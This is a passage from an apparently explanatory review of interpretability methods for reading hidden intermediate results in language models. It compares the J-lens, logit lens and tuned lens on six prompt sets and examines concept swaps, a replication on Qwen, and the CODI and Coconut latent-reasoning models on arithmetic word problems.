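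*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that non-linear methods were substantially better at locating variables in a competition based on the benchmark. But a method that flexible may be able to compute a carry from digits that the model stores separately, so its success would be weaker evidence that the model itself uses a carry.

A researcher can learn more by writing each rival account as a procedure and calculating what it predicts for the same intervention. The table compares what the two-path account and two forms of the textbook account predict when we change one group of Claude's features during 36 + 59. In one form of the textbook account, the model reads the carry from the features for the last digits, and in the other, it computes the carry separately from the original numbers.

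| Features replaced | Textbook, carry read from these features | Textbook, carry worked out separately | Rough size and last digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| "6 plus 9" by "8 plus 8" | 96 | 96 | 96 |
| "6 plus 9" by "4 plus 4" | 88 | 98 | 88 |
| "6 plus 9" by "1 plus 2" | 83 | 93 | 93 |
| "near 92" by "near 86" | 95 | 95 | 85 |

The first row, like the experiment on the journal citation, swaps in another pair of digits that carries a 1, so it can't separate the accounts. Replacing the features with those for 4 plus 4 is not enough either, because 88 is both the textbook result without a carry and the number ending in 8 closest to 92. Each account predicts a different pair of answers for the last two rows. Answers of 93 and then 85 would be good evidence for the two paths. The predictions in the last row assume that, under the textbook accounts, the features for rough size are a by-product that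 the model does not use.

The same approach works for the subtraction problems. With z = m − 11 and b = z + 22, raising m by 1 raises the answer by 1 whether the model works step by step or chains the numbers. With z = 11 − m, raising m by 1 lowers the answer if the model works step by step and raises it if the model chains the numbers. The researcher should test many problems and report how often each account is right and how often none is. Models can use different partial sums for different inputs, as Pîslar and colleagues found for three-number additions, so the best account may cover only some of the problems.

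A model may take more steps than a researcher expects. Transformers can learn to add around a cycle in a single step, so a model asked which month comes six months after August could go directly to February. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B instead does ordinary addition, which here would give 8 + 6 = 14, and then converts the result to a month. It does the same for days and hours, with a different conversion for each. A researcher who looked only for a representation of the position in the cycle would miss the 14. To check that the model represents 14 and not 2, a researcher could move the relevant activation into a question about the time on a 24-hour clock. If the activation represents the ordinary sum, the model should answer 14:00. If the sum has already been converted to the second month, the model should answer 2:00, if it gives a sensible time at all.

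## Six sets of prompts for comparing readout tools

A model may add 36 + 59 without computing a carry, so a tool's failure to find one is only weak evidence against the tool. Comparing several tools on the same prompts partly solves this problem, because a step that the model skipped is missing for all of them. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* compares three tools on six sets of prompts, each built around known intermediates. The tools are the logit lens, the tuned lens (an older refinement of the logit lens), and Anthropic's own Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which is the refined lens that showed 21, 42 and 49 in turn on "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =".

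### Three ways to read a layer

The logit lens reads every layer as if it used the coordinates of the final layer. The J-lens first translates the activation into those coordinates. It does so with a Jacobian, a table that gives the sensitivity of each output number to each input number. If adding 0.01 to one entry of an activation adds 0.02 to some entry of the final vector, the table has a 2 in that place. For each layer, the researchers compute

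J = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h(t)

Here h(t) is the residual stream at token position t in that layer, and h_final(t′) is the final residual stream at the same position or a later one. The average runs over positions and over 1,000 passages of ordinary text, each 128 tokens long. The readout is then

p = softmax(W · norm(J · h))

If J leaves h unchanged, this is the logit lens.

The averaging separates a concept's usual effect on the model's output from its effect in one prompt. When the question is about the number of legs, strengthening the "spider" direction in the activations makes "8" more likely. Across ordinary text, strengthening it mostly makes words about spiders more likely, so the average links the direction to the word "spider".

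Counting the effect on later positions also matters. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (Nanda, 2026), written at Anthropic's request, gives the example of a model that recalls "basketball" as soon as it reads "Michael Jordan", long before it would output that word. Versions of the J-lens that count only the effect on the current position do little better than the logit lens.

*J-Space* shows the difference on Gemma 3 4B, a small open model with 34 layers. Given "FACT: the animal that spins webs has", the logit lens showed "spider" and "legs" only after layer 26. The J-lens showed "spiders" at layer 21 and ranked it first from layers 22 to 24.

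The tuned lens also inserts a matrix, along with a constant vector:

p = softmax(W · norm(A · h + b))

Researchers train A and b separately for each layer to bring p as close as possible to the model's final prediction, so the tuned lens learns which outputs tend to follow which activations. The J-lens instead measures how the later layers respond to small changes, without using the final prediction as a target.

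### The prompts and the score

In all six sets, the intermediate appears in neither the prompt nor the predicted output. Four of the sets resemble examples from elsewhere in the study:

- Multihop: the model has to identify the spider before it can give the number of legs.
- Multilingual: asked in Chinese for the opposite of "small", the model represents the English word "big" before it answers in Chinese.
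- Order of operations: in 3² − 2, the model needs the 9 before it can subtract.
- Poetry: after "The soldier marched into the night," the model settles on "fight" as a rhyme before it starts the next line.

In the association set, a text suggests a concept without naming it. In the typo set, the intermediate is presumably the word the writer meant to type.

Every intermediate is a single token because the lenses can only score single tokens. For each prompt, the researchers chose one token position in advance and applied each lens there at every layer. They counted an intermediate as recovered at k if it ranked among the top k tokens at any layer. Pass@k is the share of intermediates recovered at k.

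To get one number per tool, they plotted pass@k against the logarithm of k and took the area under the curve, scaled so that a tool that always ranks the intermediate first scores 1. The logarithm makes the top ranks count most. If k ran from 1 to 1,000, an intermediate would contribute 1 to the average if its best rank was 1, two thirds if it was 10, and one third if it was 100.

| Lens | Recovering intermediates | Predicting the model's next token |
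|---|---|---|
| J-lens | Best on all six sets | Worst through most of the layers |
| Logit lens | Close behind on multihop and association, far behind on the other four | Between the other two through most of the layers |
| Tuned lens | Behind both, with almost nothing recovered on association and poetry | Best at every depth |

The J-lens doesn't need much data to win. It beat the other two with as few as 10 passages in the average.

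### Why the best predictor finds the fewest intermediates

The tuned lens comes last at recovering intermediates because it is trained to predict what the model is about to say. One multihop prompt has the intermediate "Mars" and the answer "red". From earlier to later layers, the J-lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red". The tuned lens showed "red" from 38% of the way through the model onward, and "Mars" appeared only at lower ranks in some layers. At a layer where the model has identified Mars but not yet its colour, ranking "Mars" first would count as an error in the tuned lens's training.

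The tuned lens can also carry out part of the task itself. If activations that represent Mars often precede the word "red", training can make the matrix A map those activations to "red", much as a linear probe can add 6 and 5 even if the model hasn't. An early "red" from this lens is therefore poor evidence that the model has computed the colour. Nanda similarly argues that regression in general picks up whatever later layers usually compute from a concept. A Jacobian measures the effect of a change too small to trigger that further processing.

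In roughly the first third of the model, the tuned lens hardly depends on the prompt. The researchers found that A was close to the identity matrix there and that the improvement over the logit lens came from b, which is the same for every prompt. On the association and poetry sets, the next token at the chosen position is a full stop or a line break, so a lens designed to predict the next token is unlikely to show anything else.

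A test of next-token prediction can thus rank these tools in the wrong order for studying latent reasoning. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* (2026) reports that the J-lens lost to the logit lens at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. Its main measure was the rank of the model's own next token, and Anthropic's study also found the J-lens worse on that measure. The J-lens also did worse on the following five tokens, which counts more against it because the method averages over later positions. But neither measure tests for an unstated intermediate, and these models are very small.

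### What a high score can hide

Pass@k rewards a tool for listing the right word and does not penalise it for wrong ones. A tool that returned the same hundred common animals, colours and planets for every prompt would recover many intermediates at k = 100 without reading anything from the model. A similar problem occurred in the GPT-2 replication. When only the largest 1% of the entries in J were kept, the lens appeared to beat the logit lens at 7 of 11 layers, but across 60 prompts it ranked only nine different tokens first, all of them filler such as commas and spaces. Common tokens are often the correct next token, so a lens can score well on ranks by always listing them first.

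The intermediates in Anthropic's six sets are meaningful words, so filler would not help there. Random hits are not a serious worry either, because a tool that listed ten random tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 at each of 25 layers would include the right one for about 0.25% of prompts. Related words are a bigger problem. As with chance matches in Patchscopes, searching every layer gives a wrong word such as "ant" many chances to reach the top ten, so taking the best layer increases false alarms as well as recoveries.

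All three lenses benefit from being scored at their best layer, though perhaps not equally. A readout that changes from layer to layer produces more distinct words, and so has more chances of a match, than one that repeats "red" from 38% of the depth onward. This might account for a little of the tuned lens's deficit, but it could not explain why that lens recovers almost nothing on two sets.

A simple control would be to count how often wrong words from the same category reach each rank, such as "ant" or "crab" when the answer depends on "spider". Other experiments in the study give some idea of the result. The researchers asked Claude to copy an unrelated sentence while concentrating on something such as citrus fruits, and checked whether the lens ever ranked the target first. It almost never did without the instruction to concentrate. This is reassuring, but the test was easy because nothing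 in a sentence about a painting suggests an orange. Numbers were harder. When Claude Opus 4.5 had to count the characters in a line, between 14% and 56% of the numbers that the lens ranked first were correct, depending on how the researchers worded the request. These percentages reflect both the lens's errors and the model's miscounting.

A correct reading can also mislead. When the researchers told Claude to imagine that a piece of JavaScript was Python, "python" rose sharply in the lens, but a separate probe for features of real Python code, built to exclude what the lens reads, hardly moved. The lens correctly showed that the concept was present, but the concept reflected the instruction rather than the code.

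An unexpected intermediate also adds nothing to the score, even if the model uses it. For "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7", a designer would list 21 and 42. On Claude Sonnet 4.5, the J-lens also showed "doubled", as if the model had merged the multiplication sign and the 2 into one operation. When the researchers replaced "doubled" with "tripled", the answer changed from 49 to 70, which is 21 × 3 + 7.

### Exchanging one concept for another

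The test with "tripled" is a coordinate swap, which the researchers also used to change "spider" to "ant" and the answer from 8 to 6. Each token has its own J-lens vector, a direction in the residual stream. Let V be the matrix whose two columns are the vectors for "spider" and "ant". The swap has three steps:

1. Measure how much of each vector the activation h contains: c = V⁺h, where V⁺ is the pseudoinverse of V, which allows for any overlap between the two vectors.
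2. Exchange the two entries of c to get c′. If h contained 5 units of "spider" and 1 of "ant", it should now contain 1 of "spider" and 5 of "ant".
3. Put the difference back: h′ = h + V(c′ − c).

The rest of the activation stays the same. The researchers did this at every token position over a band of layers and let the model continue.

To see how often this works, they took 50 two-hop prompts and replaced each intermediate with a random one from the same category. A trial succeeded if the answer that fits the replacement became the model's most likely output. This happened in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Damaging the activation would rarely produce the one answer that fits a random replacement, so the successes are good evidence that the model uses these directions. In the failed trials, the model may have taken another route, or the vector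 may have captured only part of its representation. Swaps along the vectors of the logit lens and the tuned lens succeeded less often in all three models, so the J-lens did better at swapping intermediates as well as at reading them.

The model might still store the intermediate elsewhere as well as in the J-lens vectors. The study defines J-space as the set of activations that a few J-lens vectors, usually no more than 25, can form when added together in positive amounts. At any one position, the J-space part accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in the model's activations.

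For each of 90 two-hop prompts, the researchers found the direction of the intermediate without using the lens. To get a direction for China, for example, they averaged the activations over prompts that hint at China in different ways and ask different questions about it, then subtracted the average for all the intermediates. They split this direction into a part inside J-space, which typically held 10–15% of its variance, and a remainder, and swapped each part separately.

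| Part swapped | Answer changed to match |
|---|---|
| J-lens vectors for the two words | 60% |
| J-space part of the averaged direction | 61% |
| Remainder | 28% |
| Remainder, with the intermediate's J-space part held at its original value | 6% |

The small J-space part therefore produces most of the effect. The drop from 28% to 6% suggests that the remainder acts mainly by causing later layers to write the new country into J-space. But holding the J-space part fixed also keeps the original country there, where it competes with the replacement. The 6% therefore shows only that the J-space part outweighs the remainder when the two conflict, and the remainder may still contribute something on its own.

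Deleting J-space content tests whether the model needs it. The researchers removed the ten strongest J-lens vectors at each position, except any for tokens the model was about to output. When they did this across the widest band of layers, accuracy on the two-hop prompts fell from near perfect to near zero, while scores on multiple-choice questions and on finding answers in a passage barely changed. Performance on mathematics problems fell much less when the model could write out its steps. Because the deletion removes many concepts at once, it shows that two-hop answers depend on something in J-space, but not that they depend on the particular intermediate the designer had in mind.

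### Whether "France" already contains "Paris"

A swap could succeed even if the model doesn't reason in steps. For the prompt "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is", Nanda suggests that the vector for Paris might be roughly the vector for France plus a "capital city" direction. The model could then work out in parallel that the topic is French and that the answer is a capital, and add the two together. Replacing "France" with "China" would change the answer to "Beijing" even though the model never looked up a country's capital. More simply, the vectors for France and Paris might be so similar that changing "France" also changes "Paris" a little.

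The reply uses the same comparison of depths that counted against a hidden "6" in the vector for "ant". On either explanation, replacing "Paris" directly should work at the same layers as replacing "France", and at least as well, but swaps of the intermediate took effect about 17 percent earlier in the median. Nanda finds this convincing and points out that in the middle layers, replacing the intermediate was much more effective than replacing the answer. However, a median allows exceptions, and the researchers measured it only on successful trials. To claim that the model used the intermediate on a particular prompt, a researcher would need to run both swaps on that prompt.

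Another test applies the same swap to different questions. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary of the study, describes replacing "France" with "China" in questions about the capital, language, continent and currency. Claude answered "Beijing", "Chinese", "Asia" and "Yuan". These answers rule out a vector that contained only the capital, but not one that carried several facts about China from which the question selected one.

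The arithmetic example is harder to explain in this way. The researchers replaced each intermediate value in "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7" with 63. Replacing 21 raised the probability of 133 (63 × 2 + 7), and replacing 42 raised the probability of 70 (63 + 7). If the vector for 63 encoded a fixed final answer, both replacements would have favoured the same number. The results fit a model that applies the remaining steps to whatever value is present.

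Patching experiments that don't use the lens support this order of steps. On Opus 4.5, the researchers averaged activations over problems whose first sum was 21, did the same for another value, and added the difference between the two averages at one layer at a time. This changed the answer about 71% of the way through the model and had no effect much earlier or later. For the 42, it worked at a depth of about 79%, and for the 49, in the last few layers. The agreement with the lens is valuable because the two methods find their directions differently, but it comes from a single arithmetic template.

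### The same tests on another model

Nanda, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia repeated parts of the study on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model from another company. They built a J-lens from 25 passages and wrote new prompts to suit the model's abilities. They scored recovery by an average of ranks instead of pass@k, and swaps by the change in the probability of the new answer. For comparison, they also read and swapped the answer and the Chinese word for the intermediate.

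| Prompt set | Result on Qwen 3.6 27B |
|---|---|
| Multilingual | Replicated for both reading and swapping |
| Typo | Replicated |
| Association | Low scores, which Nanda still counts as a success |
| Multihop | Swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate |
| Poetry | Failed |
| Arithmetic | Failed |

The multihop result is the most important disagreement because the objection about France and Paris predicts it. Nanda's explanation is that the two-hop questions Qwen could answer were too easy and included many pairs like France and Paris, whose vectors are closely related. That is plausible, but it means that the swaps on Qwen do not show that the model used the intermediate. The reply from depth therefore has to be established again for each model and set of questions.

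On association, Nanda checked examples by hand and found relevant words ranked well above others, though not the single word that the scoring accepted. The scoring is too narrow, since a text that suggests grief might equally suggest "loss" or "mourning". But judging by eye after a low score is more lenient than the original test. For poetry and arithmetic, he gives experimenter error and the weaker model as possible reasons for the low scores. Patching with averaged activations, as was done on Opus 4.5, would help to separate these explanations, because it could reveal an intermediate that the J-lens had missed.

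Nanda is nevertheless persuaded that models keep intermediate values in a shared format and that the J-lens reads this format better than the logit lens does. He expects the J-lens to miss some concepts and produce many false positives, and recommends it more for suggesting hypotheses than for confirming them.

### Intermediates that the lens misses

Requiring single-token intermediates makes the test easier than ordinary use. When the intermediate was "photosynthesis", the J-lens could show only the fragment "phot". The researchers tried 126 more multihop prompts with intermediates of one to four tokens, and the J-lens found far fewer of the longer ones. An alternative called the template lens averages activations from passages in which a given word would come next, so it can have a vector for "photosynthesis" or "Tchaikovsky". Its success hardly depended on the intermediate's length. However,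 it sometimes skips to the answer too early, as the tuned lens does, and its users have to choose its vocabulary in advance.

Swaps can fail even for single-token words. The experiment that applied one swap to several questions included 48 trials each for countries, months, animals and number words. Swapping countries gave the expected answer in 42 trials, while swapping number words never did. Swaps tended to fail where the lens had shown the original word only weakly. The study suggests that the number-word swaps may have failed because the model calculates with small whole numbers outside J-space, or because it represents them in a shared format that does not line up with the vectors for the number tokens.

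In the longer calculation on Sonnet 4.5, swapping the computed 21 or 42 changed the answer, but swapping the 4 or the 17 from the prompt had essentially no effect, which suggests that the first addition happens outside J-space. Number vectors can therefore work for results the model has computed, even if they fail for numbers in the prompt. To choose between the two explanations, a researcher could find a direction for each small number without the lens and test it on several operations. If the same direction changed the answers to all of them, the model would have a shared format that the lens misses. If each operation needed its own direction, the calculation would probably be separate from J-space.

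Line wrapping is the clearest case of a quantity that the model uses but the lens does not show. The researchers gave Claude passages broken into lines of roughly equal length. To continue a passage, the model has to track how many characters fit on a line. Claude broke its lines at about the right place, but almost no numbers appeared in the lens. Swapping every count in the forties for the matching count in the sixties did not move the line breaks.

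The count appeared when Claude was asked a different question about the same kind of passage. When asked for the length of a line, Claude answered 46, the lens showed numbers at 20 positions, and the swap changed the answer to 65. When asked only for the first letter of the count, Claude answered "F", and the swap changed this to "S", as expected for a number in the sixties. The results were similar across eleven passages. If a researcher had used line wrapping as a seventh set of prompts, the J-lens would have failed on it, but that failure would not have shown that the model was not counting.

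## Word problems solved in six hidden vectors

In an ordinary model, an intermediate result can appear at any layer and token position, so a tool can miss it if applied in the wrong place. A latent chain-of-thought model narrows the search, because if it solves a problem in steps, the intermediate results should be in the latent vectors it feeds back to itself. CODI (Continuous Chain-of-Thought via Self-Distillation) is a method for training such models, usually with six vectors.

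Researchers have tested CODI models mainly on school arithmetic. One problem asks how many people are on a team of 3 after it recruits 5 new members and each member then recruits 2 more. The expected steps are 3 + 5 = 8, 8 × 2 = 16 and 8 + 16 = 24, so the known intermediates are 8 and 16.

### A teacher and a student in one model

*CODI* (Shen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) trains a single network in two roles. As the teacher, it reads the question and learns to write out the steps and the answer. As the student, it reads the same question, produces six vectors in place of the steps, and learns to give the answer. A small additional network processes each vector before the model reads it back in.

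The two roles meet at the token just before the answer, which is the colon in "The answer is:". There, training pulls the student's activations towards the teacher's. The full training loss is

L = α · L_teacher + β · L_student + γ · L_align

L_align = average over layers of |h_teacher − h_student|

The first two terms fall as each role gives the correct text more probability, and α, β and γ weight the terms. Training reduces L_align by adjusting only the student's activations. The loss only pushes the six vectors to leave the model in roughly the state that the written steps would have produced, and it doesn't specify what any of the vectors should contain.

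Shen and colleagues leave the last written step out of the training text. If the teacher wrote "8 + 16 = 24", it could copy the 24 into its answer, and its activations at the colon would hold little for the student to learn from. A CODI version of GPT-2 small solved 43.7% of GSM8k, a set of school word problems. The score fell to 31.7% when the training text included the last step, and to 24.5% without the alignment term.

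The logit lens can read many of the intermediates from the vectors. On problems the model answered correctly, the lens's five highest-ranked tokens included the reference values 97.1% of the time when there was one intermediate, 83.9% with two and 75.0% with three. These figures don't measure how often wrong numbers also reached the top five.

When Shen and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 to write only the intermediate results they had decoded from CODI, it solved 34.0% of the problems, almost ten percentage points less than CODI. The gap could come from additional information in CODI's hidden vectors or from some other benefit of training with a teacher.

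### What the vectors add to accuracy

In Shen and colleagues' experiments, a CODI version of Llama 3.2 1B, a small open model from Meta, solved 55.6% of GSM8k problems, while a version trained only to give answers solved 30.9%. The vectors may not account for all of this difference, because the CODI model also practised writing out solutions, which may have taught it arithmetic that it can use with or without the vectors.

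A December 2025 study of Llama 3.2 1B removed this advantage by training one model to answer directly, after six hidden vectors, or after written steps. All three modes share weights and received the same training.

| Test | Direct answer | Six vectors | Written steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8k | 36.7% | 41.6% | 42.1% |
| MultiArith (arithmetic word problems) | 67.8% | 83.3% | 80.4% |
| SVAMP (arithmetic word problems) | 45.8% | 48.5% | 48.5% |
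| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 67.2% | 66.9% | 64.8% |

The vectors raised accuracy by more than 15 points on MultiArith but only about 5 on GSM8k. Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, repeated the comparison and found an even less consistent benefit. With separately trained Llama models, CODI beat the direct-answer model by 26 points on GSM8k, but in a single three-mode model, the direct mode beat the latent mode by 2.4 points. With GPT-2 small, CODI's lead shrank from 25 points to 5.9. *CODI-Qwen3-8B (answer-only)*, by the pseudonymous developer cds-jb, reports a similarly small gain in a larger model, from 45.9% with direct answers to 49.3% with the vectors.

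In *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) deleted the six vectors from a finished CODI version of Llama, and its accuracy on GSM8k fell from 44.6% to 23.5%. Part of the fall may come from the unfamiliar format, because in training the model had always had the vectors when it was not writing out steps. The three-mode comparison is a better guide to what the vectors add, and it suggests that the model can solve most of these problems without them. A correct intermediate in a vector could therefore be a by-product on many problems.

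### The 8 and the 16

The Llama study examined what the vectors contain using 1,000 prompts. These came from 20 templates for three-step problems like the one about the team, filled with numbers from 1 to 10. On the team problem, the logit lens showed 8 at the third vector and 16 at the fifth. Across the full set, the corresponding intermediates had a high probability at the same two vectors. The final answer did not appear in any of the vectors, probably because the teacher never learned to write the last step.

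The 16 is the more informative of the two readings because the model could reach the answer without it. Everyone on the team of 8 brings in 2 people, so the team triples, and 8 × 3 gives 24 directly. A 16 at the fifth vector suggests that the model uses the longer method it practised in writing, which calculates the 16 new people first and then adds them to the original 8.

The intermediates also had a high probability on problems that the model got wrong. This suggests that the model often fails at the last step, as DeepSeek seemed to on sums of two recalled numbers. The wrong answers could show where the model fails. If it often answered 16 to the team problem, for example, it would be stopping one step early.

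### Replacing the stored values

To test whether the model uses these values, the researchers replaced one vector at a time. They chose ten combinations of numbers, put them into the 20 templates, and compared three kinds of replacement:

- An average of vectors from other prompts with the same intermediate values.
- An average of vectors from prompts with different intermediate values.
- A random vector.

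Replacing the third or fifth vector with an average from prompts with different intermediate values clearly lowered accuracy, while using an average from prompts with the same values left it unchanged. Neither average had an effect at the other positions. This is good evidence that the third and fifth vectors carry something specific to the numbers in the problem. But prompts with the same intermediate values may also share some of their original numbers, especially with only ten combinations, so this test alone doesn't show that the vectors carry the 8 and the 16.

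A second test was more precise because it involved predicting a specific new answer. Suppose another problem has the steps 4 + 6 = 10, 10 × 3 = 30 and 10 + 30 = 40. If its fifth vector carries the 30, putting that vector into the team problem should change the answer from 24 to 8 + 30 = 38. An answer of 40 would suggest that the vector carried the finished answer, and an answer of 32 would suggest that it carried only the factor of 3.

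The researchers averaged the fifth vectors for each value of the second intermediate and inserted these averages into other problems. The predicted answer appeared much more often than with a random vector or no replacement. This held whether the averages came from the same template or from different ones. The model must therefore sometimes use the value in the fifth vector.

The model often kept its original answer, however. The prompt still contained 3, 5 and 2, and the lens showed that the model could partly work out the intermediates and the answer while reading them. A failed replacement might therefore mean that the model recalculated the 16 from the prompt, or that the averaged vector was a poor copy. The researchers tried this test only on the fifth vector. Replacing the 8 in the third vector with a 10 would also be useful, because a model that works step by step should then produce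 20 at the fifth vector and answer 30.

To remove the competing information, the researchers averaged the model's activations on each prompt over 50 versions of its template with different numbers. This preserved the structure of the problem but blurred the numbers, and the model almost never answered correctly. They then put latent vectors back in:

| Vectors supplied with the blurred prompt | Effect on accuracy |
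|---|---|
| The problem's own vectors | Recovers to about 20% |
| Averages from prompts with the same intermediates | Recovers to about 20% |
| Averages from prompts with different intermediates | No recovery |

With the original prompt, accuracy was 55%, so the vectors alone restored a little over a third of it. The averages, which came from different prompts, did as well as the problem's own vectors. This suggests that the information the model uses from the vectors in this setting is mostly the intermediate values. In the team problem, the model needs only 8 and 16 for the last step, so the remaining loss of accuracy is harder to explain. The model may normally combine the vectors with the numbers in the prompt, or the blurred prompt may disrupt the last step.

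Aswal and colleagues got a stronger recovery with a broader patch. They ran CODI on a prompt with a different answer, then restored the original activations at all the latent positions at once. This brought the output closer to the original than restoring the prompt positions did. But activations inside the network can hold more than the vectors passed between rounds, possibly including the final answer, so this patch doesn't show that the intermediates alone are enough to restore the output.

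A researcher running a replacement test can also check for the wrong answer. When cds-jb replaced all six vectors in the Qwen model with those from an unrelated problem, accuracy fell from 52.0% to 44.2%. The model gave the other problem's answer only 1.1% of the time, about as often as expected by coincidence. We would expect this if the vectors hold intermediates, because the model would still take its last step from the original question. If that question ends by subtracting a discount, inserting 10 and 30 from a recruitment problem would not produce the recruitment problem's answer, 40. The templates in the Llama study avoid this difficulty because the researcher can calculate which answer should follow.

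### Counting the steps

*Scratchpad Thinking* (2025) reports that CODI alternates between storing numbers at even-numbered steps and calculating with them at odd-numbered steps. Interfering with the number representations did the most damage at even steps. When the researchers forced the model to answer early, accuracy jumped after odd steps.

This seems to conflict with the Llama study, where the third and fifth vectors mattered most. But the result depends on how one counts. Six rounds of feeding vectors back produce seven vectors, because the marker that opens the reasoning produces one before the first round. The Llama study seems to count this as the first vector. Replacing the last two vectors with random ones did no harm, although the fifth vector mattered, so the last two must be the sixth and seventh. On that count, the sequence is:

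| Round | Vector read in | Vector produced | Finding in the Llama study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening marker | – | First | – |
| 1 | First | Second | – |
| 2 | Second | Third | The vector holds the first intermediate |
| 3 | Third | Fourth | – |
| 4 | Fourth | Fifth | The vector holds the second intermediate |
| 5 | Fifth | Sixth | Accuracy jumps after this round |
| 6 | Sixth | Seventh | Accuracy does not rise further |

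If *Scratchpad Thinking* numbers the rounds, the two studies' findings agree well. The intermediates appear at the end of rounds 2 and 4, and accuracy jumps after round 5. If it numbers the vectors as the Llama study does, their findings conflict on which vectors matter most. So the words "even" and "odd" alone don't show whether the findings are consistent.

Other work on CODI reports intermediate results at differently numbered vectors. Shen and colleagues describe one at a vector they label as the second. In *neverix's Shortform*, the pseudonymous researcher neverix repeated their analysis on GPT-2 and found the results at odd-numbered vectors. *Latent Reasoning Sprint 3*, from a series of posts on the Llama model, reports that intermediate answers were more often detectable at even-numbered vectors. But its numbering starts at 0, so its vectors 2 and 4 may be the third and fifth of the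 Llama study.

The analysis by neverix also suggests how calculation and storage could alternate. The odd-numbered positions attended to the numbers they needed, and the even-numbered ones attended mostly to the position just before. Later calculations then looked up earlier results at the even-numbered positions. This makes sense because a vector that leaves the last layer in round 2 reaches later rounds only through round 3, which reads it in and stores data derived from it. The position that produces the 8 is therefore one before the position that stores it, even if a researcher uses the same number for both.

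*Latent Reasoning Sprint 4* points out that the answer, too, can draw only on this stored data, and suggests that this is why random replacements late in the sequence do no harm. This fully explains the result for the seventh vector, which no round reads. But round 6 does read the sixth vector, so the lack of an effect there is a finding about what the model needs.

The evidence for a strict cycle is weaker in the later work. *Latent Reasoning Sprint 4* found that even and odd vectors separate clearly along the directions in which the vectors vary most, but the stored data didn't show this separation. In the Qwen model, deleting the third or fourth vector lowered accuracy the most, by 3.6 and 3.4 points respectively, while deleting the second didn't lower it. The largest losses came from neighbouring vectors, which doesn't look like an alternating pattern, though the test problems varied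 in length, which could obscure one.

The series of posts also shows why the known intermediates need to be correct. Early on, its author used a tuned lens on the team problem, saw 10, and mistook it for the final answer, which is 24. The expected intermediates don't include 10, though it might reflect 5 × 2, the number of people the five new members recruit. *Latent Reasoning Sprint 3* later tried a problem whose answer is 360, and the tuned lens showed 720 and 350 at the first two vectors. The author concluded that the earlier result might be specific to one prompt and that the tuned lens might show only potential outputs.

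### The same pattern in other models

Aswal and colleagues tested whether the readable pattern comes from CODI's training. They applied the logit lens to several versions of GPT-2 and counted how often a vector showed one of the intermediates in the reference solution. A similar alternation appeared in Coconut, which is trained differently, and even in a model trained only to write out its steps, when the researchers forced it to process latent positions. The alternation's strength and peak positions differed between models.

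Another comparison model read a series of learned "pause" tokens in place of the vectors. It had no feedback between positions, so it could not pass a result from one round to the next as CODI does. The lens found intermediates in this model more often than in CODI, yet the model solved only 26.4% of the problems, compared with CODI's 41.8%. Removing the pause tokens reduced its accuracy by 5 points, while removing CODI's vectors reduced CODI's accuracy by 16. The rate of readable intermediates is therefore a poor measure of how much a model depends on them.

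In the CODI version of Llama 3.2 1B, Aswal and colleagues found no strict alternation. This doesn't refute the Llama study, which used a separately trained model and problems with a fixed structure, whose intermediates fall at the same two vectors every time. In GSM8k, the number of steps varies, so an average over many problems could hide a pattern within each type. But the finding means that the cycle is not a general property of CODI models, and that the case for the 8 and the 16 depends mainly on the replacement tests.

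### Why the vectors are readable

The templates made these tests possible but limit the conclusion. Every problem had exactly two intermediate values, so the researchers could learn where each one appeared and average over many examples. Real word problems vary in length and may be solvable in more than one way. Dilgren and Wiegreffe searched the vectors for complete solutions to more varied problems, and Liang and Pan trained CODI on chains of calculations with different numbers of steps.

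CODI's training also makes readable vectors likely. The same network learns to write steps such as "3 + 5 = 8" and "8 × 2 = 16", and the student then learns to reach the state that such steps produce. When Shen and colleagues used a separate, already trained model as the teacher and did not teach the student to write steps, the student's vectors no longer decoded into anything meaningful. Its accuracy also fell to 27.1%, so it may have failed to learn the intermediate calculations, or it may have represented them in a form that the lens can't decode. Restoring the student's training on written steps raised its accuracy to 42.2%.

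A model that learned to use its vectors without written solutions might develop a less readable format, so the logit lens's success on CODI is weak evidence that it would work on such a model. A researcher could test how much the written steps influence the vectors by changing those steps. For the team problem, the teacher could learn to write "3 + 5 = 8" and "2 + 1 = 3", leaving 8 × 3 for the answer. If the fifth vector then showed 3 and no vector showed 16, the intermediates would depend on the solution the teacher learned to write. If 16 still appeared, the model's tendency to take the route through 16 would not come from its teacher's text.

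## Searching hidden vectors for a complete reasoning trace

Dilgren and Wiegreffe went beyond fixed templates and searched the vectors for a complete solution, from the numbers in the question to the answer. Each problem in the datasets comes with a reference solution, called the gold trace, and they checked whether the vectors contain it. A trace in the vectors can explain an answer only if the answer depends on the vectors, so they tested for that dependence first.

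### Coconut and the three datasets

Besides CODI, they studied Coconut (chain of continuous thought), which Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*. Training starts with written solutions. At stage k, latent vectors replace the first k written steps, and the model learns to predict the remaining text, which by the last stage is only the answer. The training rewards a vector for helping to predict later text, not for preserving the step it replaced.

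Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained separate models on three datasets. GSM8k-Aug is a version of GSM8k with 385,620 training problems, and its gold traces are lists of equations. PrOntoQA has six-step true-or-false questions about invented categories. In ProsQA, which Hao and colleagues designed to require more search, the model must choose which of two categories something belongs to.

In one ProsQA question, the prompt contains the statements "Tom is a terpus", "Every terpus is a brimpus" and "Every brimpus is a lempus", scattered among many others. The question is whether Tom is a lempus or a scrompus. The intermediates, terpus and brimpus, appear in the prompt, so a tool that finds them in a vector may have found words copied from the prompt. This makes it especially important to test whether the model uses the vectors.

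### Whether the models need their vectors

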